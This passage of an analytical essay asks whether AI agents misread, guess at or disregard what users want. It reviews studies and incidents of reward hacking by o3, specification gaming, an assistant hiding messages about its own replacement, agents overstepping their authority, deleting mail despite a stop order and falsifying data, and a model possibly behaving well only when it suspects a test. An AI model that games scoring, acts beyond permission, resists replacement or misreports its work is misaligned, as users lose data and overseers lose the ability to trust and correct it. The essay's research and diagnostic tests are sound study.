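An agent whose goal is instead to free as much space as possible deletes files the employee wants because they take up room. If she showed it that her own plan would free even more space, it would follow her plan without coming to care about her wishes.

An agent can also be indifferent to whether its reading of a user is right. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) describes a similar attitude towards truth in *On Bullshit*. He tells how Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered with disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt thinks the reaction was absurdly intolerant, if it happened, but that it identifies something real. Pascal was not lying, because she did feel bad, but it bothered Wittgenstein that she had taken no trouble over whether her description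 was accurate.

A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. A bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, does not let the truth guide what he says and hides that fact, though what he says may still be true. Similarly, an agent that replies "Understood" to every request and then acts on whichever reading comes first may still delete the right files. Its fault is that it would have said and done the same if the evidence had favoured a different reading.

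In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbots produce bullshit in this sense. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains that soft bullshit is any utterance made without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. The three hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to write convincing text and not to represent the world. They are more tentative about calling its output hard bullshit, which requires treating ChatGPT as having intentions. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* treats Frankfurt's category as partly moral and challenges its use for language models.

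Research on models' internal activity suggests that they represent some facts about the world, including whether their own answers are true. This weakens the philosophers' reason for calling models indifferent to the truth, but their conclusion may still be right, because a bullshitter can know the truth and not let it guide what he says. A model's indifference is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much its answers change when the evidence changes.

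Two papers link this indifference to training on human preferences. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that such training rewards satisfying people, so that "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing pushes the model towards accuracy. This claim is too strong, because graders mark down the errors they notice. It may be more accurate for users' intentions than for facts, since a grader who didn't write a request usually can't tell what its author meant. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of indifference to truth and finds that this kind of training is associated with more indifference. In particular, true but misleading statements became more frequent and more harmful. "I've removed the old exports" could be one of these, since it is true in one sense of "old" but leaves the employee with a false belief about her files.

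Finally, an agent can know what a user wants and deliberately follow a rule instead. Suppose company policy forbids anyone to delete exports less than a year old without a manager's approval. The employee makes clear that she wants every file from the retired tool deleted, including some that are 60 days old. The agent deletes the files the policy allows it to, keeps the rest, tells her why, and offers to ask her manager. It has understood her and declined to do part of what she wants, but it still cares about her wishes, because it follows them wherever the policy allows and would delete the remaining files if the policy changed.

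Such an agent is at fault only if the rule is bad or doesn't apply. Suppose an earlier instruction says that "old" always means more than 90 days, and the user explains that this time she means the retired tool. An agent that keeps deleting by date is following the rule in a way that defeats its purpose. To her, it would look much like the agent that wants to free space.

### Whether caring needs feeling

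People often use "care" for a feeling. They may say that an undertaker who arranges a funeral perfectly but feels nothing for the family doesn't really care. Someone who uses the word this way could object that a machine without feelings can't care about anything, so it is trivial that a genie knows and doesn't care.

However, none of the five steps refers to feelings. The Outcome Pump has none, and it kills the man's mother because of the futures it has been set to favour. If it had felt sorry for her but favoured the same futures, she would still have died. People can also feel sympathy for someone and do nothing to help. The argument depends only on the functional sense of caring, in which a system's behaviour changes with its belief about what the user wants.

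That definition does need tightening, because the swindler satisfies it by changing his behaviour with everything he learns about his victim's wishes. Likewise, an agent trying to free space might learn that the employee would be upset to lose recent files and would stop the job, and so wait until she has logged off to delete them. To count as caring, the agent must change its behaviour to give the user what she wants, even when it gains nothing else by doing so.

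During the 2023 dispute, one participant asked people who say that language models only predict human preferences, and don't share them, what evidence would show the difference. Under the tighter definition, one possible answer is what the model does when it knows what the user wants but has been given a reason to do something else, especially when nobody is likely to find out.

Feelings may still matter in other ways. If a system had them, people might owe it some consideration. In people, feelings also help make care dependable. A colleague who would feel terrible about losing the auditors' file will probably think of it even though nobody mentioned it, and will show the same concern when the job involves mail or money instead of exports. An agent without feelings would have to get that breadth of concern from its training, and one that has learned to respect users' wishes about files may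 not respect their wishes about anything else.

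## Telling misunderstanding from disregard in real systems

An agent that knew what the employee meant and ignored it would leave the same files missing as one that had misread her. Suppose again that she types "Delete the old exports", means the retired tool's files (reading B), and loses 800 other files because the agent deletes everything older than 90 days (reading A). Three diagnoses fit the loss:

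- *Misreading.* The agent believed that she meant A.
- *Guessing.* The agent was unsure whether she meant A or B, and deleted by date without finding out.
- *Disregard.* The agent believed that she meant B and deleted by date anyway.

When a user means B and an agent acts on A instead, misunderstanding, guessing and disregard differ in the probability the agent gave to B when it acted. That probability is near 0 if the agent misread her, near 1 if it disregarded her, and somewhere in between if it guessed. What the agent believed an hour earlier, or writes an hour later, is only evidence of that probability. The boundaries are not sharp. An agent that thinks A and B equally likely and permanently deletes the files anyway is already taking little account of her wishes. An agent that openly declines part of a request because of a legitimate company policy does not count as disregarding her.

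The right fix depends on the diagnosis. Better evidence about the employee's wishes prevents misreading, and a habit of asking first prevents harmful guesses. Neither helps with disregard, because in that case the agent already knows what she wants. The company can protect its exports in all three cases by withholding permission to delete them, but it needs the right diagnosis to predict what the agent will do with its mail or money.

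### A model that disowned its own plan

A well-documented case that looks like disregard involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do without help, gave o3 programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes how o3 sometimes tried to get a high score by interfering with the scoring instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which means scoring well by doing something the people who set the task did not want.

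On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in this way in 0.7 percent of runs. The cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring program on RE-Bench may have made it easier for o3 to think of cheating, though those tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

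After o3 produced one such plan, the testers asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks where it cheated, it reliably answered that its conduct matched what users wanted. The same model's cheating therefore looks like disregard on some tasks and misunderstanding on others.

The testers also added various instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few to detect a modest effect, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 48 to 85 percent. But if o3 had cheated only because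 it misunderstood what the user wanted, telling it not to cheat should have had a large effect.

METR could not diagnose every case. On one task, o3 often tried to read an answer key that did not exist, and the testers still counted this as cheating. On another task, models used programming operations that the instructions forbade. METR left that task out of its tally because the models might have learned to break the rule for a better score or might just have forgotten it.

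### Rival explanations of the cheating

Forgetting cannot explain why o3 planned to cheat after being instructed not to, because METR counted the plans that o3 described in its first response to that instruction.

METR also considers whether o3 saw the tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. In that case, o3 misread the testers, who wanted an ordinary solution. This would explain why o3 sometimes approved of its own conduct, but it fits poorly with the ten "no" answers and the failure of plain instructions. METR used the version about real scientific research to try to rule this explanation out, but admits that the story was contrived in a way o3 would probably notice, and o3 would have less reason to worry about the scientists if it doubted they existed.

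The ten answers are limited evidence because they all concern one plan. Asking whether a plan fits the user's intention may also suggest that it doesn't, and an agent trained to be agreeable might answer "no" for that reason. It is somewhat reassuring that o3 did not always answer "no" on METR's other tasks. A better check would be to ask o3 the same question after honest solutions and see whether it said those went against the user's intention too. The answers also came after the plan, so they show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it did so while planning.

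Records of o3's reasoning help a little with timing. OpenAI ran METR's detector over 2,752 earlier queries and shared the 15 most suspicious records, along with 10 chosen at random. The flagged reasoning contained the same plans that o3 had described in its output, so the cheating was not an accidental result of clumsy programming. But a plan to get around the scoring doesn't show that o3 considered what the user would think.

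*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a LessWrong post, found the behaviour easy to reproduce. It describes ten runs of one of the tasks, and a second model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten.

The remaining explanation is habit. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a high score on the problems the model attempted. If a trick sometimes earned a high score in training, the model may use it later even when no reward is given. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its results in these tests. Habit is compatible with disregard, because someone can know that a habit is unwelcome and still have it. But a model acting from habit differs from Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and pursues something else, because a habit need not serve any further aim.

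### Specification gaming in other kinds of work

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) provides evidence that training plays a role. It compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed its instructions more often after this training, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in the others. This fits the idea that gaming is a habit learned in training, since much of this training uses coding problems. Some of the increase may be due to greater ability, because models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat before the extra training.

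The study used eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model had information that a program would check only whether every answer was present and correctly formatted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a salesperson's assistant could reach its quota only by recording a sale that did not count. All the leading models tested gamed their instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. These are 2025 models, although the study is newer.

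Two of the settings are especially useful for diagnosis because they compare a situation in which ignoring the instructions benefits the model with one in which it doesn't. In one, a customer-service model had instructions to end each conversation with a link where the customer could rate it. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for satisfied ones. In the other, an e-mail assistant had to decide whether its user should read a colleague's message that recommended replacing either the assistant itself or an unrelated tool. If the assistant had merely misjudged which messages matter, it should have hidden both kinds about equally often. Hiding messages about its own replacement more often suggests that its own prospects influenced the decision, though a user might also need one kind of recommendation less than the other.

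Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then told the models what not to do, such as not to send the rating link selectively. This lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting, so those models may have thought that doubtful sales were acceptable until they were told otherwise. The instruction had much less effect in two coding settings where one test required a wrong answer, so that a model could pass every test only by writing code to produce that answer. Some models may have taken the tests as the definition of what the user wanted, but this is harder to believe when they have been told not to write code to fit particular tests.

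All six models in that comparison gamed their instructions more at high reasoning effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If the models were misreading users out of haste, more reasoning should have reduced the gaming.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do what the user asked and then do something she never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses her account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

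The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the task without them. They ran four models (GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5) at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

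Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Their figure does not support this, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong. *SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a similar rate of 19.51 percent, but it also searches for situations that provoke overstepping. Both figures measure how often agents overstep in such situations, and neither measures how often users create them.

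The rate also doesn't show why agents overstepped, but some of the comparisons are relevant to the cause. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high (19.1 percent). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a closely related job that the user hadn't mentioned, than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (23.5 versus 17.6 percent). Agents may have learned to be suspicious of attacks but still treat a chance to be more helpful as permission.

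Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. This is consistent with many of the failures being guesses that a question could have prevented. But the simulated user refused any forbidden action that the agent proposed, which gave agents that asked an advantage, and agents may also have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The clearest case of disregard would be an agent that asked about an action, was told no and did it anyway. The 14.0 percent may include such agents, but it also includes agents that asked about something else.

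In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, including clean-up requests much like the exports. In one, a folder held some rubbish, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the company's passwords. Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, which differed only in whether the user stated what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0 to 17.1 percent for one model and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

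These models mostly respected a limit when it was stated, which suggests that violations came from misreading or guessing. The size of the effect is less certain, because stating the limit made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for the first model in a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied the files, the wording and the traps.

Qu and colleagues also found that the framework mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of scenarios in Claude Code, which they ran without its permission checks, and in 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. The model presumably understood the requests about equally well in both, so a high rate of overstepping isn't necessarily due to a fixed trait of the model.

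### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, attributes misconduct in coding mainly to eagerness to finish the job and a tendency to assume that anything is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. That assumption is hard to place among the three diagnoses because it misreads what a user's silence means but is also convenient for an agent trying to finish the job.

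At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around barriers such as "access denied" errors in 64 percent of runs. When a second model rejected a command and told it not to try anything similar, it persisted in only 5 percent. The two tests used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that Sol often treated an error message as a technical obstacle and a refusal as a prohibition. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19 percent of runs and never persisted after a refusal.

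The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar comparison on Astra with a single kind of task. It simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when it was not told whether the internet was out of bounds, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

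Astra's written reasoning discussed the limits of the exercise in every one of a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, so the large drop doesn't necessarily show that it hadn't understood them. It often asked the user for permission, and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as automated in some cases. An agent that asks for permission, gets no answer and acts as if the answer had been "yes" knows that it lacks permission. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, so it may have thought that nobody would be harmed. The Institute is running further tests of this game explanation.

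An explicit prohibition gives the agent both information about what the user wants and an order. An agent that obeys only orders would therefore improve as much as one that had lacked information. To tell these agents apart, a tester can supply the information without the order. For the exports, the tester could leave the request as it is and add a message in which the employee tells a colleague that she is getting rid of the retired tool's files. An agent that had misread her should now switch to reading B. An agent that ignores the message but obeys a direct command did not lack information.

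Apollo Research, another outside tester, ran a similar test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000. Astra almost certainly didn't think, even without that explanation, that the researchers wanted false labels, so the explanation probably changed how much weight it gave their wishes rather than how it understood them.

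*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, argues that a model pretending to be well behaved could pass many of these tests. The results do not show that Astra is pretending, but OpenAI's own findings make the possibility harder to dismiss. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. Testers therefore have less evidence for telling a guess from disregard than METR had with o3.

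On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

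An agent that proceeds without permission could fit any of the three diagnoses. If it lies about what it did, disregard is a more likely explanation, since an agent has little reason to hide an action it thinks the user wanted. But a false report can also result from an error or from a habit of describing every job as complete. Whatever its cause, a false report deprives the user of evidence, because the agent's own account is usually the first clue to what went wrong.

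### Summer Yue's inbox

An incident in February 2026 shows how misleading an agent's account of its own actions can be. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) retells it from what Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote at the time. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real e-mail account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset."

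Despite this apparent confession of disregard, the agent may no longer have had her rule when it started deleting. It had followed the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software has to shorten or drop older material when a job grows too long. SmarterArticles infers that her rule was lost this way. If so, the agent was presumably left with only a job about archiving and deleting mail.

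Lost context explains the timing better than the alternatives. The agent had no score to maximise and no obvious reason to treat a real inbox as a game. A trained habit of finishing jobs may well have contributed, but that habit alone would have caused trouble on the test inbox too. The best explanation combines the two, with the agent falling back on the habit once the rule was no longer in its context.

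Lost context less easily explains why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the software worked through a batch of deletions. Or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be disregard, whatever caused the first deletions. Only a log of what reached the model, and when, could settle this.

The agent's confession adds little evidence about whether it misunderstood or disregarded her. Her question restated the rule, so the agent could say it remembered the rule even if it had no other record of it. It might also have reread her original message after deleting the mail, and so remembered the rule only when it replied. Assistants also learn in training to accept blame gracefully. A fluent account of a failure may not reflect its cause, as with the shopping agent that explained its order of eggs.

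A tester could check how reliable such confessions are by asking about a rule that the user never gave: "Do you remember that I told you to keep every newsletter?" If the agent apologises for breaking that one too, its apology for breaking the real one is no evidence. The tester could also ask it to state the user's rules without a hint. The best test would be to restore the text that the model had in view just before the first deletion, then run the agent again on a copy of the inbox, with and without the rule in that text. The deletions came from lost context if the agent waits for approval whenever the rule is present, but not if it deletes mail either way.

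The first deletions in Yue's case therefore probably came from an unusual kind of misreading. The agent had understood her request correctly but later acted on a version that was missing half of it.

### What a tester can change

The same approach works for the exports. A tester with a copy of the storage can repeat the job with one change at a time, running each version enough times to distinguish the effect of the change from chance variation.

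Clarifying the instruction by replacing "old" with "made by the retired tool, whatever their age" should correct an agent that misread it or guessed, but should do little for one that already knew what she meant. Telling o3 not to cheat was a test of this kind.

One test is to repeat the instruction word for word just before the agent acts. An agent that misread it will probably misread it again, because the same words still fit both readings, although a good listener would take the repetition as a hint that something was wrong. The test is most useful for detecting an instruction the agent has lost track of, because repeating it puts it back in the agent's recent input.

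To remove the reward, the tester arranges things so that the agent gains nothing, by its own standard, from ignoring the user. If the tester suspects that the agent deletes by date because that frees more space, the copy can contain files chosen so that both readings free the same amount. An agent that deleted by date to free more space should then follow the user's wishes, since it loses nothing by doing so. One acting from habit should keep deleting by date, at least until further training changes the habit. For an agent that guesses, the result depends on why it didn't ask. If it was trying to finish quickly, removing the advantage of speed should make it ask more.

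These are tendencies, and a single test can mislead. An agent that disregards unstated wishes but obeys direct orders will comply once the user clarifies, so it will look as if it had only misread the request. An agent that recognises the test may behave well throughout. The table divides misreading and disregard by cause and shows the behaviour to expect under each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Instruction clarified | Same instruction repeated | Reward for ignoring it removed |
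|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading: the words fit another reading | Failure stops | Little change | No change |
| Misreading: the instruction was lost | Failure stops until the instruction is lost again | Failure stops until the instruction is lost again | No change |
| Guessing | Failure stops | Little change, unless the agent takes it as a hint | More questions if the agent was hurrying, otherwise no change |
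| Disregard for the sake of a reward | Failure continues, unless the agent obeys explicit orders | Failure continues | Failure stops |
| Disregard from habit | Failure continues, perhaps less often | Failure continues, perhaps less often | Failure continues |
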